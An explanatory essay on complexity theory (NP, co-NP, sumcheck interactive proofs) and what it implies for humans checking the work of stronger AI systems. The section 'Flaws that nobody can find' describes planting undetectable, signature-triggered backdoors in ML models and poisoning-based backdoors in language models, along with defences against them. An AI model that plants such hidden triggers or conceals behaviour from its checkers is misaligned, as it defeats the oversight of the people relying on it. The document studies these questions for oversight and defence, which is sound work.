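# Do NP and interactive proofs show that checking needs no generative insight?

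## What does it mean to check an answer without being able to find it?

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. A recurring observation in the field is that a proposed answer is often far easier to check than to find. Basu and Sabin (2026) point out in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that filling in a Sudoku can be painstaking, while checking a completed grid takes seconds. Complexity theorists turned this observation into exact definitions and proved theorems about them. These theorems seem to support the claim that a weak party can confirm an answer from a much stronger one without trusting that party or reproducing the reasoning behind the answer.

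That claim matters to people who hope to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from one of its models, and the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) remarked in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had so far understood almost none of the proofs. Someone in that position needs a way to tell good work from bad. Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, think complexity theory gives reason to expect one. Others doubt that the theorems support this, and much of the disagreement depends on what the definitions require.

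### Searching and checking, with numbers

*Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP* (Wigderson, 2009) uses the number 1541 as an example. The problem is to find two whole numbers, both larger than 1, that multiply to give 1541. This is a search problem, meaning that a solution is an object someone has to produce. The plain method is to try dividing by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on. The search can stop at 39, because two factors of 40 or more would multiply to at least 1,600. The twenty-second try, 23, divides evenly, and the other factor is 67.

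A checker given 23 and 67 only has to multiply them. That takes four single-digit products (3×7, 2×7, 3×6 and 2×6) and a little addition, ending with 161 + 1,380 = 1,541.

The gap between twenty-two divisions and one multiplication is small, but it widens quickly as the numbers get longer. Multiplying two k-digit numbers by the school method takes k² single-digit products, so doubling the length of the factors makes checking take four times as long. The search has roughly ten times as many candidates to try for every two digits added to the number being factored.

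| Number to factor | Single-digit products to check (factors of equal length) | Divisions to search by trial, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1541 | 4 | 38 |
| 20 digits | 100 | about 10¹⁰ |
| 100 digits | 2,500 | about 10⁵⁰ |
| 270 digits | 18,225 | about 10¹³⁵ |

The bottom row describes a real case. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) published the two 135-digit factors of a 270-digit challenge number. He had found them on 19 September, using Anthropic's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software. Mathematicians have much faster methods than trying 10¹³⁵ divisions, but the job still took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is a year's work for one graphics processor), according to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. An ordinary laptop can multiply the two factors to confirm the answer in well under a second.

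Complexity theorists draw the line between manageable and unmanageable growth at polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on inputs of length n, it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³. When the input is a number, n is how many digits it has rather than its value. Trial division does not run in polynomial time, because 10 to the power n/2 eventually outgrows every fixed power of n. P is the class of problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. It includes multiplication, sorting a list, and finding the shortest route between two towns on a map.

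It is not known whether ordinary computers can factor numbers in polynomial time. No one has published a method that does, and the security of RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, depends on there being no fast method. In November 2026 rumours spread that an AI laboratory had broken RSA, but the paper at the centre of them leaves it intact (Ferreira, 2026, *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*).

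### The formal condition

Theorists usually state their definitions for decision problems, whose only answers are "yes" and "no". Factoring becomes the question of whether N has a divisor greater than 1 and no greater than k. For N = 1541, the answer is "yes" when k is 30 and "no" when k is 20.

Switching to the yes-or-no version of factoring loses little, because a fast program for that version could also be used to find factors quickly. For 1541, someone could ask with k set to 20 (no), 30 (yes), 25 (yes), 23 (yes) and 22 (no), which would identify the factor 23 in five questions. The same halving method would find a factor of the 270-digit number in about 450 questions.

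NP can now have its exact definition. A decision problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, and a polynomial p that limits the length of y, such that for every input x:

*x is a yes-instance exactly when there is some y, of length at most p(|x|), that makes V(x, y) accept.*

The length of the input is written |x|. In the example, x is the pair (1541, 30), y is 23, and V checks that 23 lies between 2 and 30 and divides 1541. The string y is called a certificate because it is short and lets someone confirm a correct answer quickly. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP, because V can ignore the certificate and solve the problem directly.

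The algorithm V applies what can be called an evaluation predicate, a rule that determines whether each candidate answer counts as correct. One example is "greater than 1, at most k, and divides N." This predicate applies to every number, including numbers nobody has thought of trying, and it existed before anyone proposed an answer. In textbook problems the predicate comes with the question, so it is easy to forget that somebody had to write it.

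Lance Fortnow gives another example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A Meta employee must find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if a colleague supplies a list of 300 names, the employee can confirm that they are all friends by looking up each of the 44,850 pairs.

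Suppose instead that no such group exists. The colleague may have no short proof of that, because the definition of NP guarantees short certificates only for "yes" answers. Factoring also has them for "no": the complete factorisation 23 × 67 shows that 1541 has no divisor from 2 to 20, because a computer can quickly confirm that both factors are prime. No comparable certificate is known for the group of friends. An essay in Inference describes the same asymmetry in logic, where it is easy to verify that some assignment of true and false makes a formula true, but no efficient method is known for verifying that none does.

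This affects ordinary requests too. It is easy to check that a given tour of these cities is under 1,000 kilometres. Calling it the shortest tour also implies that no shorter one exists, which a map of the route does not establish.

### The prover and the verifier

We can think of the certificate as coming from a prover, an untrusted party that supplies an answer and tries to convince a verifier of it. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier is trusted but limited to polynomial time, and it accepts or rejects the prover's claim, in this case by running V.

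The words "exactly when" in the formal condition give two guarantees. Completeness means that the verifier accepts an honest prover with a true claim, so in NP every yes-instance has a certificate that works. Soundness means that a false claim fails whatever the prover does, so in NP no certificate works for a no-instance. Soundness is absolute in NP, but it holds with high probability in interactive proofs, where the verifier questions the prover and makes random choices.

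Completeness and soundness are each worthless alone, since a verifier can be perfectly complete by accepting everything or perfectly sound by rejecting everything. More realistically, suppose the Meta employee checks only 100 of the 44,850 pairs, chosen at random. The check is still complete, because an honest list always passes, but it catches a list with one missing friendship only about once in 450 times.

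Soundness makes the theory attractive to anyone facing a cleverer opponent. A prover with every computer on Earth still can't produce a divisor of 1541 between 2 and 20, because there isn't one. Extra intelligence doesn't help a prover get a false claim accepted, provided V applies the right rule.

The verifier also doesn't need to know where the answer came from. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260", the name of another challenge number. Lu said almost nothing about the method beyond claiming, possibly as a joke, to have used pencil and paper. Reports conflicted about whether AI had helped. Hall explained in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that anyone could confirm the result with a single division.

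### What nobody has proved

Problems in NP are quick to check by definition, but this does not show that they are hard to solve. The claim that some of them cannot be solved quickly, known as P ≠ NP, is a conjecture.

If it were false, a polynomial-time algorithm could find any certificate that a polynomial-time verifier could check, and the verifier would not, in principle, need the prover at all. Wigderson spells out what would follow: one short program could take any mathematical statement and a page limit, and quickly produce a proof of that length if one existed. (Only in principle, though. Fortnow notes that P might equal NP by way of an algorithm too slow ever to use.)

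Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, mainly because nobody has found a fast algorithm for any of a large family of problems called NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP. Finding the group of 300 friends is an instance of such a problem. Thousands of people have worked on these problems for half a century, often with money at stake. Their failure is good evidence, but people have sometimes found things only after a long search.

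It is unclear whether a proof that P ≠ NP is close. Fortnow, writing on 3 December 2026, did not expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine". A week earlier, Basu and Sabin report, Aaronson had written that for the first time he felt a proof was not far off. That same week Anthropic had published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that concerns computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. That result does not settle P versus NP because, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the algebraic circuits it limits could be much weaker than ordinary computation.

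### Three senses of generative insight

Whether the people who divided RSA-260 by Lu's number needed any insight into the answer depends on what "insight" means. Complexity theory doesn't define "generative insight", and in everyday use the phrase covers three things needed to produce an answer: finding it, seeing why it is right, and having the concepts to state what counts as right. A theorem can show that a verifier doesn't need one of these without settling whether it needs the other two, so we have to ask about each separately.

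P and NP capture generative insight in the sense of finding an answer. Lu found the factor, for example, and everyone else checked it. In his essay, Wigderson treats "Does P = NP?" as the mathematical form of the question whether creativity can be automated, which makes creativity a matter of finding things that pass a known test. If P ≠ NP, then for some problems in NP no polynomial-time method finds an answer in every case, even though a verifier can still confirm the answers.

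Once someone has multiplied 23 by 67, there is nothing more to understand about why they are factors of 1541. But a proof can be checked without being understood. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is even to approximate the best solution to many problems. The proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof step by step. Aaronson quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness". So a computer could confirm the proof, but one of the people best placed to explain it could not yet say why it worked.

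How much understanding a check requires therefore depends on who or what does the checking. Wigderson compares two ways of verifying Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians spent a couple of years checking its 200 pages. In full formal logic, the proof might have run to 20,000 pages, which Wigderson estimates a simple program could have checked in one second. The mathematicians needed extensive training to follow the argument, while the program would only have had to confirm that each line followed from earlier ones by a permitted rule.

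Of the three, having the concepts that state what counts as right is the easiest to overlook, because in the standard examples someone has already worked them out. Most people learn at school what a divisor is, for instance. Defining what to look for was harder for physicists at the Large Hadron Collider. The collider produces billions of collisions a second, and Wigderson estimates that fewer than one in a million offer anything new. Computers must decide immediately which data to keep, so people had to specify beforehand what an interesting collision would look like. Writing that rule took a great deal of understanding of physics, though the computers can apply it without any.

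Wigderson is optimistic that people could write such rules for a vast number of tasks, and thinks that often they just haven't had a reason to try. "Pushing our luck a bit", he extends the idea to the pleasure of hearing a sonata or reading a novel, which might come from successfully completing some private evaluation. The collider is decent evidence for his optimism about science, but the sonata is weak evidence, because a listener's pleasure shows that a judgement took place but not whether anyone could write down a rule behind it.

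Even in mathematics, people can misstate the concepts. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) raises the possibility that someone translates a theorem into Lean incorrectly. The computer may then confirm a valid proof of a statement nobody meant to prove.

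## Does NP show that checking is easier than finding in general?

NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers someone can check quickly. Anyone who argues from NP to checking in general must therefore also assume that most questions people care about resemble problems in NP. Wigderson makes this assumption explicit, saying that for many of the important questions people seriously study, they expect to recognise a solution efficiently once they have one. For example, mathematicians can check a proof, and engineers can test a phone against its design constraints. If people can write a program that does this checking efficiently, the problem is in NP.

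NP-completeness links these problems. Wigderson's example of an NP-complete problem is packing a given set of suitcases into the boot of a car. Someone with a fast packing method could use it to prove theorems. They would translate a statement and a page limit into a list of suitcase sizes, pack the boot, and translate the arrangement back into a proof. The creativity needed for packing would be enough for every other task on the list, "as long as the verification mechanism can be formalized".

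Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, applied the contrast between finding and checking to the supervision of AI. He hoped that AI systems would do most alignment research while people concentrated on checking it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he called the underlying principle "evaluation is easier than generation" and gave P ≠ NP as only one of several grounds for it. He also pointed out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, employers can judge staff in far less time than the work takes, and reviewers for a large AI conference mostly agree after a few hours on papers that took months. Leike thought these examples strongly suggested, but didn't imply, that alignment research is also easier to check than to do. He listed exceptions to the principle too, such as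 recognising a forged signature.

Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, argued that checking is generally easier than finding, relying more on experience than on complexity theory. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI, who had argued that people could not check any AI plan powerful enough to end the danger from other AI systems. Yudkowsky thought such a plan would use facts about the world that people don't know, so they couldn't trace its consequences. He compared them to people in the thirteenth century looking at the design of an air conditioner, who would not see why cold air comes out. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) called Yudkowsky's claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".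 Asked for examples, he mentioned recognising a good computer science paper, comparing a physical theory with existing observations, and testing a graphics processor.

The people with the air conditioner could switch it on and feel the air. Most of Christiano's examples allow such a trial, whereas Yudkowsky had in mind plans that can't be tested before they are carried out for real. Leike left the matter open for computer code. If a program might contain something malicious, a reviewer can't run it to see what happens, and rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Experience in research and development is good evidence about work that people can try out safely, but much weaker evidence about work they have to judge before anyone tries it.

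### A class defined by easy checking

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that the argument from NP is close to circular. P ≠ NP, if true, means only that some problems with easy-to-check solutions are hard to solve. It doesn't imply anything about how often checking is easy.

The informal evidence has the same weakness. Leike observes that a sport has to be easy to follow or nobody would watch it, and Wigderson observes that an engineering task usually comes with testable constraints "or no one would take it on". Both remarks help to explain why easily checked tasks are so common, but they also suggest that people avoid tasks where they couldn't recognise success. A survey of existing jobs and games would miss such tasks. Leike's example of nutritional supplements gives some idea of what happens when people buy things they can't check. Testing a pill takes laboratory equipment,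 and the market is full of poor products.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, thinks supplements are more typical products than smartphones are. He considers the goods around his house, including a keyboard, a water bottle and a refrigerator, and expects that a thorough investigation of almost any of them would reveal defects he would have paid to avoid, had he known to look. Manufacturers have little reason to fix defects that buyers don't notice. One reader replied that looking closely at popular products had mostly revealed clever features, and that a buyer only needs to end up better off, not to own the best possible refrigerator. Neither gave a count, but the reader's point matters for AI because checking well enough to benefit from someone's work is a lower standard than checking well enough to rule out serious defects.

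Even within NP, P ≠ NP is a weaker claim than "checking is easier than finding." Fast algorithms may fail only on inputs that nobody encounters in practice. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity, notes that P ≠ NP could coexist with neural networks, and with programs for solving logical formulas, that work well on the problems people care about. For those problems, finding would be easy too. The conjecture also concerns families of problems with ever longer inputs. A program that just prints the right answer solves any single question quickly, so we can't infer from P ≠ NP how hard it was to find a particular safety plan for a particular AI system.

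In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, one participant claimed that most real-world problems lie outside NP, and gave the example of choosing the refrigerator that best serves the buyer's own long-term values. Nobody knows how to write a formula that accepts the right refrigerator and rejects the others. Another participant replied that complexity theory doesn't classify this question at all, because it has neither an exact statement nor a method that solves it. Counting how many assignments make a logical formula true, by contrast, probably lies outside NP but has both an exact statement and a slow method that works. The reply seems right, and it further weakens the argument from NP. A theorem about a larger class than NP might help with the counting problem, but it couldn't help with the refrigerator until somebody wrote down an evaluation predicate.

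### Programs that halt and numbers with two prime factors

Wentworth also gave an example where the predicate is clear but generating is easier than checking. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running for ever. Writing one that halts is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. If such a program H existed, someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then loops forever if H predicts that D will halt, and halts if H predicts that D will run forever. H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

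This doesn't contradict the theory of NP, partly because the writer can choose any one program, while the checker must handle every program anyone might submit. In the definition of NP, by contrast, the prover and the verifier both start from the same input x.

Christiano's answer was that a customer doesn't have to accept every submission. Suppose the customer asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. It halts only if those axioms are inconsistent, so the customer would send it back and ask for another. A program with no loops or recursion is easy to accept, because it must run out of instructions.

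This policy is sound but incomplete, because the customer never accepts a program that doesn't halt but rejects some that do. Those rejections matter little here, since it is easy to write programs that clearly halt. But if every good solution to a task were obscure to the customer, the customer would reject them all and get no help. The policy also relies on the customer recognising what is unclear, and Wentworth's worry was about an adversary who writes a program that seems obviously fine but isn't.

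Semiprimes, the products of exactly two primes, provide an example that doesn't depend on Turing's impossibility result. Anyone can make one by multiplying two primes, such as 23 and 67. But if a checker is given only the product, 1541, there is no known method, fast in general, for confirming that it is a semiprime without factoring it. Making the 270-digit challenge number that Weis factored took only two large primes and one multiplication.

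But the maker can hand over the two factors. The checker can then quickly multiply them and test whether each is prime. A cheat who multiplied three primes together has no pair of primes that would pass. So "is this number a semiprime?" is in NP, and checking was difficult because the maker withheld the factors.

The same remedy works for hashing, one of Leike's exceptions. Hashing turns a file into a short string from which nobody can feasibly recover the file, so it is easy to hash a picture of a dog but very hard to tell that a given string came from one. If the maker supplies the picture, though, anyone can hash it again and compare the results. A handwritten signature is harder to check this way, because the signer has no picture or pair of factors to show, and a bank clerk still has to judge the signature itself.

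### Can the verifier always choose an easier proof?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, gave a general version of this reply. Wentworth's example fixes what the checker has to work with. Complexity classes classify decision problems, and a decision problem can have many proof systems. If people may choose the proof system freely, Kosoy argued, checking is never harder than generating. The argument runs as follows:

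1. Take a decision problem and a complete and sound verifier V for it.
2. Suppose that a generator G can find a proof that V accepts whenever one exists, and outputs "nope" when none does.
3. Build a new verifier, V′, which ignores anything the prover sends. V′ runs G on the problem, accepts if G finds a proof, and rejects if G outputs "nope".
4. V′ is complete, because G finds a proof for every yes-instance. It is sound, because for a no-instance G has no proof to find.
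5. Running V′ takes about as long as running G. Checking in the new system therefore costs no more than generating did in the old one.

This reasoning puts every problem in P inside NP, and Kosoy calls that part trivial. The substantial claim is that for some problems, some proof system makes checking feasible, but none makes finding a proof feasible. For halting, no G works on every program, so the argument doesn't conflict with Turing's theorem.

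The argument depends heavily on step 2, which requires G to produce a proof, whereas Wentworth's programmer produced only a program. G also has to be right about every instance, including those where the correct output is "nope". An AI system doesn't meet these conditions if it usually gives good answers but neither it nor anyone else can turn its process into a proof. A verifier can insist on proofs from such a system, as Christiano would, but Kosoy's argument doesn't guarantee that the verifier will get any.

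In step 3, V′ checks the work by doing it again. If G needs a data centre for a month, so does V′, and a person who turned to an AI system because the problem was beyond them can't run V′ either. Kosoy's argument refutes the claim that checking can be harder than generating a proof. But people supervising a stronger system would need checking to be easy enough for a weak verifier, and the argument doesn't show that it is.

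### Showing a flaw and showing that there is none

Christiano's other main reply concerned adversaries. He conceded that it can be extremely hard to tell whether software has a security hole, since an attacker can hide a single mistake anywhere in the code and the defender has to check all of it. But confirming a particular hole is usually easy once someone points it out, and a person overseeing an AI system could use other AI systems to point out holes.

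Christiano had looked at entries to a contest for C programs that appear innocent but secretly misbehave, and thought that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody explained them. Wentworth answered that people would seldom notice a flaw too subtle to recognise, so not having seen one is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. Christiano replied that difficulty comes in degrees. If flaws that nobody can confirm are common, there should also be flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and people could look for those. In software, they could also settle an argument about a flaw by carrying out the attack. That is a fair test, so his claim about confirming flaws is more than a guess, at least for code.

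The claim that there are no flaws has a different logical form. Let F(x, y) be a quick test of whether input y makes program x misbehave. "x has a flaw" means that *some* y passes the test. That y is a certificate, so the claim is in NP. "x has no flaw" means that *every* y fails the test, which puts the claim in co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Most theorists believe that NP and co-NP are different. If they are, then for some problems in co-NP no proof system gives every "yes" answer a short certificate. This conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could decide both kinds of claim.

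A program that reads 64 bits of input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs. One bad input is enough to prove that the program has a flaw, and anybody can check this by running the program on that input. Showing that there is no bad input by testing them all would take around 585 years at a billion a second. Some programs allow a useful shortcut. For example, a program that never divides can't divide by zero, and a reader can confirm that by looking for division signs.

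In 1879 Alfred Kempe published what he believed was a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years. Percy Heawood then found a map on which Kempe's colouring method fails. Other mathematicians could follow Heawood's counterexample far more easily than they could have found it, as Christiano would predict. Until then, however, they had assumed the proof was sound because nobody had found a flaw.

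So the value of AI critics depends on how much people can infer when no critic reports a flaw. A person can check a reported flaw, but the absence of a report is informative only to the extent that the critics could have found a flaw and would have reported it. Christiano argued that delegation needs only a meaningful probability of catching misconduct, which is how auditors deal with fraud. This is plausible where people can punish a cheat or repeat the work after catching a mistake, but it is less reassuring where a single missed flaw could do irreversible damage.

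Christiano has also asked whether claims that no flaw exists might have certificates more often than the theory suggests. Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* poses the question for a neural network that takes 2n bits and outputs n numbers. An input is bad if all n outputs are negative. When n is 20, there are about 1.1 trillion inputs. If the outputs behave like coin flips, each input has about a one-in-a-million chance of being bad, so a random network should have roughly a million bad inputs. A network with none would be an astonishing coincidence unless its weights had some special structure. Christiano's "no-coincidence conjecture" is that in such cases there is a short certificate, based on that structure, that distinguishes the network from a random one with, say, 99% confidence.

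If the conjecture holds, people might be able to certify that a network lacks some kinds of bad behaviour without trying every input. Aaronson was sceptical in October 2025. He suspected that a network with no bad inputs might typically have none for "some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". By then, he and a student, John Dunbar, had worked out only which kinds of random network the question makes sense for.

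### Flaws that nobody can find

Cryptography gives the clearest examples of flaws that are easy to confirm and infeasible to find. Suppose a bank pays a contractor to train a model that approves or refuses loans. A dishonest contractor could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing the application. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a contractor can do this to any model in a way the bank can't detect by submitting applications and looking at the results.

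Their method uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and others can check the signature but can't forge one. The backdoored model gives the contractor's chosen result when an application contains a hidden valid signature. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor. If the contractor confessed and supplied one altered application, the bank could confirm the problem by running the model once.

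That fits Christiano's claim about confirming flaws, but it undermines the plan of having other AI systems search for them. If the cryptography is sound and the critic can only query the model, no polynomial-time critic can find the trigger either. An AI system that had planted the backdoor would know the key, but the bank would then be relying on the honesty of the party it wanted to check.

Reading the model's code would expose a crude version of this trick. But for one family of training methods, learning over random features, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave a second construction that is undetectable even to someone with the complete weights and training data. The contractor follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Leike cites this possibility as a caveat to his principle, because a reviewer who had never heard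 of it would miss the flaw in the training code.

A reviewer who had heard of it could choose the random numbers independently and repeat the training. This would work for the same reason as Kosoy's V′, but it would have the same drawback, which is that the reviewer would be producing a second model instead of checking the first.

Aaronson reports that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa have found technical issues with the 2022 paper, and he thinks further work is needed to clarify the situation. The results also depend on how the attacker gets the backdoor into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can act only through the labels on training examples. If training on those examples teaches a model the secret trigger rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the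 rule too. Such an attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. With the simpler key, the attacker's success and the defender's recovery of the rule rose together. With a key designed to make the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance. The result doesn't cover the 2022 constructions, where the attacker controls the randomness or the finished model. It also depends on the defender already having examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and finding those may be the hard part.

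A defender may not have to find the backdoor. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) developed ways to remove or weaken backdoors without detecting them. Their methods draw on random self-reducibility, which means that a user can sometimes work out the answer to one question from the answers to other questions chosen at random.

For example, suppose that the correct output for x is the remainder when 7x is divided by 101, and that a model is right for every x from 0 to 100 except 10, where an attacker has tampered with it. The user wants the output for 10. Instead of asking for it directly, the user picks a random number, say 37, and asks for the outputs for 37 and for 10 + 37 = 47. These are 57 and 26. Subtracting gives 26 − 57 = −31, and adding 101 gives 70, which is the correct output for 10. The method fails only if the random number is 0 or 10,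 because the user then asks for the tampered output. Repeating the method with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes failure very unlikely, though the user never learns whether there was a backdoor.

The subtraction works only because the user knows that the correct outputs follow a linear rule. The technique that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use to clean a whole model has a similar condition. The correct labels must be close to what they call a Fourier-heavy function, which roughly means that a limited number of simple periodic patterns account for most of it. They also have techniques that use fewer resources but protect only the inputs a user cares about. None of these techniques requires access to the model's code or weights, but the user still has to know something about the form of the right answers.

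## How can a weak verifier check a claim it could never work out?

The user with the tampered model got the right output for 10 by asking about 37 and 47, because the attacker couldn't predict which outputs to corrupt. Interactive proofs also rely on questions the prover can't predict. They let a verifier check some claims for which nobody knows a short certificate.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives an example about networks. Two networks are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. Suppose that G and H each have about 10,000 points, and a prover claims that they are not isomorphic. The verifier can't try every relabelling, because there are far too many. The prover could point to a feature that only one of the networks has, but when Aaronson wrote, nobody had proved that there is always such a feature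 that a verifier can check quickly. They can do this instead:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the labels on that network, and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover answers "G" or "H".
3. They repeat this 20 times, and the verifier rejects if the prover ever answers wrongly.

If networks G and H are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one was shuffled. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of G looks exactly like a shuffled copy of H, so even an all-powerful prover can only guess. It would guess correctly 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts.

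The protocol depends on the verifier's coin flips. If the verifier chose its questions by a fixed rule, the prover could work them all out beforehand and write down the whole conversation. That transcript would be a certificate, so the problem would be in NP.

*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) introduced a technique, now known as the sumcheck protocol, that can confirm that a network has *no* colouring in three colours that gives linked points different colours. A colouring proves that one exists, but nobody knows a short certificate that none exists. Theorists had long thought that interaction and randomness added only a little to NP, and they doubted that any protocol could confirm such a claim. The sumcheck protocol can also confirm many harder claims.

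### Turning a formula into a polynomial

Sumcheck checks a count. Take the formula (x1 AND x2) OR x3, where each variable is either true or false. A satisfying assignment is a choice of values that makes the whole formula true. There are eight possible assignments, and a prover claims that exactly five of them satisfy the formula. (The claim is correct. All four assignments with x3 true work, and so does the one where x1 and x2 are true and x3 is false.)

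Anyone can check eight assignments by hand. A formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible assignments, and even a list of the ones that work could be far too long to send.

Counting is useful because a claim that something doesn't exist is a claim that a count is zero. "No group of 300 users are all friends" and "no input makes this program misbehave" both have this form, provided somebody can write the condition as a formula.

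The prover and verifier begin by translating the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

- NOT x becomes 1 − x.
- x AND y becomes xy.
- x OR y becomes x + y − xy.

Applying these rules to the example gives the polynomial

*g(x1, x2, x3) = x1x2 + x3 − x1x2x3.*

On true-or-false assignments, g agrees with the formula. For example, g(1, 1, 0) is 1 and g(1, 0, 0) is 0. The number of satisfying assignments is therefore the sum of g over all eight assignments. But g also has a value at points such as (7, 10, 3), where the formula is undefined, and the protocol depends on those points.

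All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. Because 101 is prime, the numbers from 0 to 100 form a field, which means we can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except 0. In a field, two different straight lines agree at most at one point. A formula with more variables needs a larger prime, because a true count of 5 and a false claim of 106 are equal modulo 101.

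### Checking the count in three rounds

In each round, the prover sends a polynomial in a single unknown, X, and the verifier replies with a random number.

1. The prover leaves x1 as X and adds up g over the four settings of x2 and x3. The four terms are 0, 1, X and 1, so the prover sends X + 2. The verifier checks that the values at X = 0 and X = 1, which are 2 and 3, add up to the claimed 5. It then picks 7 at random. The value of X + 2 at 7 is 9, so the prover must now show that g adds up to 9 when x1 is 7.
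2. With x1 fixed at 7, the prover leaves x2 as X and adds up g over the two settings of x3. This gives 7X + 1. The verifier checks that 1 + 8 = 9, and picks 10. The new value to defend is 71.
3. With x1 = 7 and x2 = 10, only x3 is left, and the prover sends 70 − 69X. The verifier checks that 70 + 1 = 71, and picks 3. The value there is 70 − 207 = −137, which is 65 modulo 101.
4. The verifier works out g(7, 10, 3) for itself. It gets 70 + 3 − 210 = −137, which is again 65, and accepts.

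Each round replaces a claim about a sum with a claim about a sum half as long. The prover's first claim was about eight terms, the next about four, then two, and finally one, which the verifier could compute alone.

Now suppose that the prover claims six satisfying assignments. It can't send the correct first line, X + 2, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. It has to invent a line that passes the check, and then defend whatever value that line takes at the verifier's random point. Here is one attempt, with the same random picks as before:

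| Round | Prover sends | Check at 0 and 1 | Verifier picks | Value to defend | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2X + 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 7 | 16 | 9 |
| 2 | 14X + 1 | 1 + 15 = 16 | 10 | 40 | 71 |
| 3 | X + 70 | 70 + 71 = 40 (modulo 101) | 3 | 73 | 65 |

The prover passes all three checks and still fails at the end, because the verifier computes g(7, 10, 3) = 65 and not 73.

A prover with a false claim can succeed only by luck. As long as it is defending a false value, the line it sends must differ from the correct one, so the two lines agree at one point at most. If the verifier picks that point, the value to defend becomes true and the prover can answer honestly from then on. The chance of this is at most 1 in 101 per round, so over three rounds the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 3/101, about 3%. Running the protocol five times reduces this to about 1 in 43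 million.

A larger field also lowers the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2017) gives the general bound on this chance as m·d/|F|, where m is the number of variables, d is the highest power of any variable, and |F| is the size of the field. In practice, people often use fields with at least 2¹²⁸ elements.

The verifier can announce each number as soon as the prover has sent its line, but no earlier. A cheating prover who knew that the verifier would pick 7 could open with 32X + 88. This line's values at 0 and 1 are 88 and 120, which add up to 208, or 6 modulo 101. At X = 7 its value is 312, or 9 modulo 101, which is the true value. The prover could then answer honestly and get the false claim accepted.

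For the same reason, a record of the conversation may not convince a third party, who can't tell whether the verifier picked 7 before or after seeing the line. But anyone can check the factors 23 and 67 by multiplying them.

### The last step

Until the last step, the verifier checks only that the prover's statements agree with one another, and the table shows how easily a liar can make them agree. The verifier uses the formula only in the last step, when it computes g(7, 10, 3), and that computation exposes the lie.

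The verifier can evaluate the formula at 7, 10 and 3, even though these aren't truth values, because it has the formula written out and can replace each AND and OR with arithmetic. A black box that only answered "true" or "false" for true-or-false assignments wouldn't give it that value directly. With three variables, the verifier could reconstruct 65 from the box's eight answers, but with 300 it would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ answers, which is the work it was trying to avoid.

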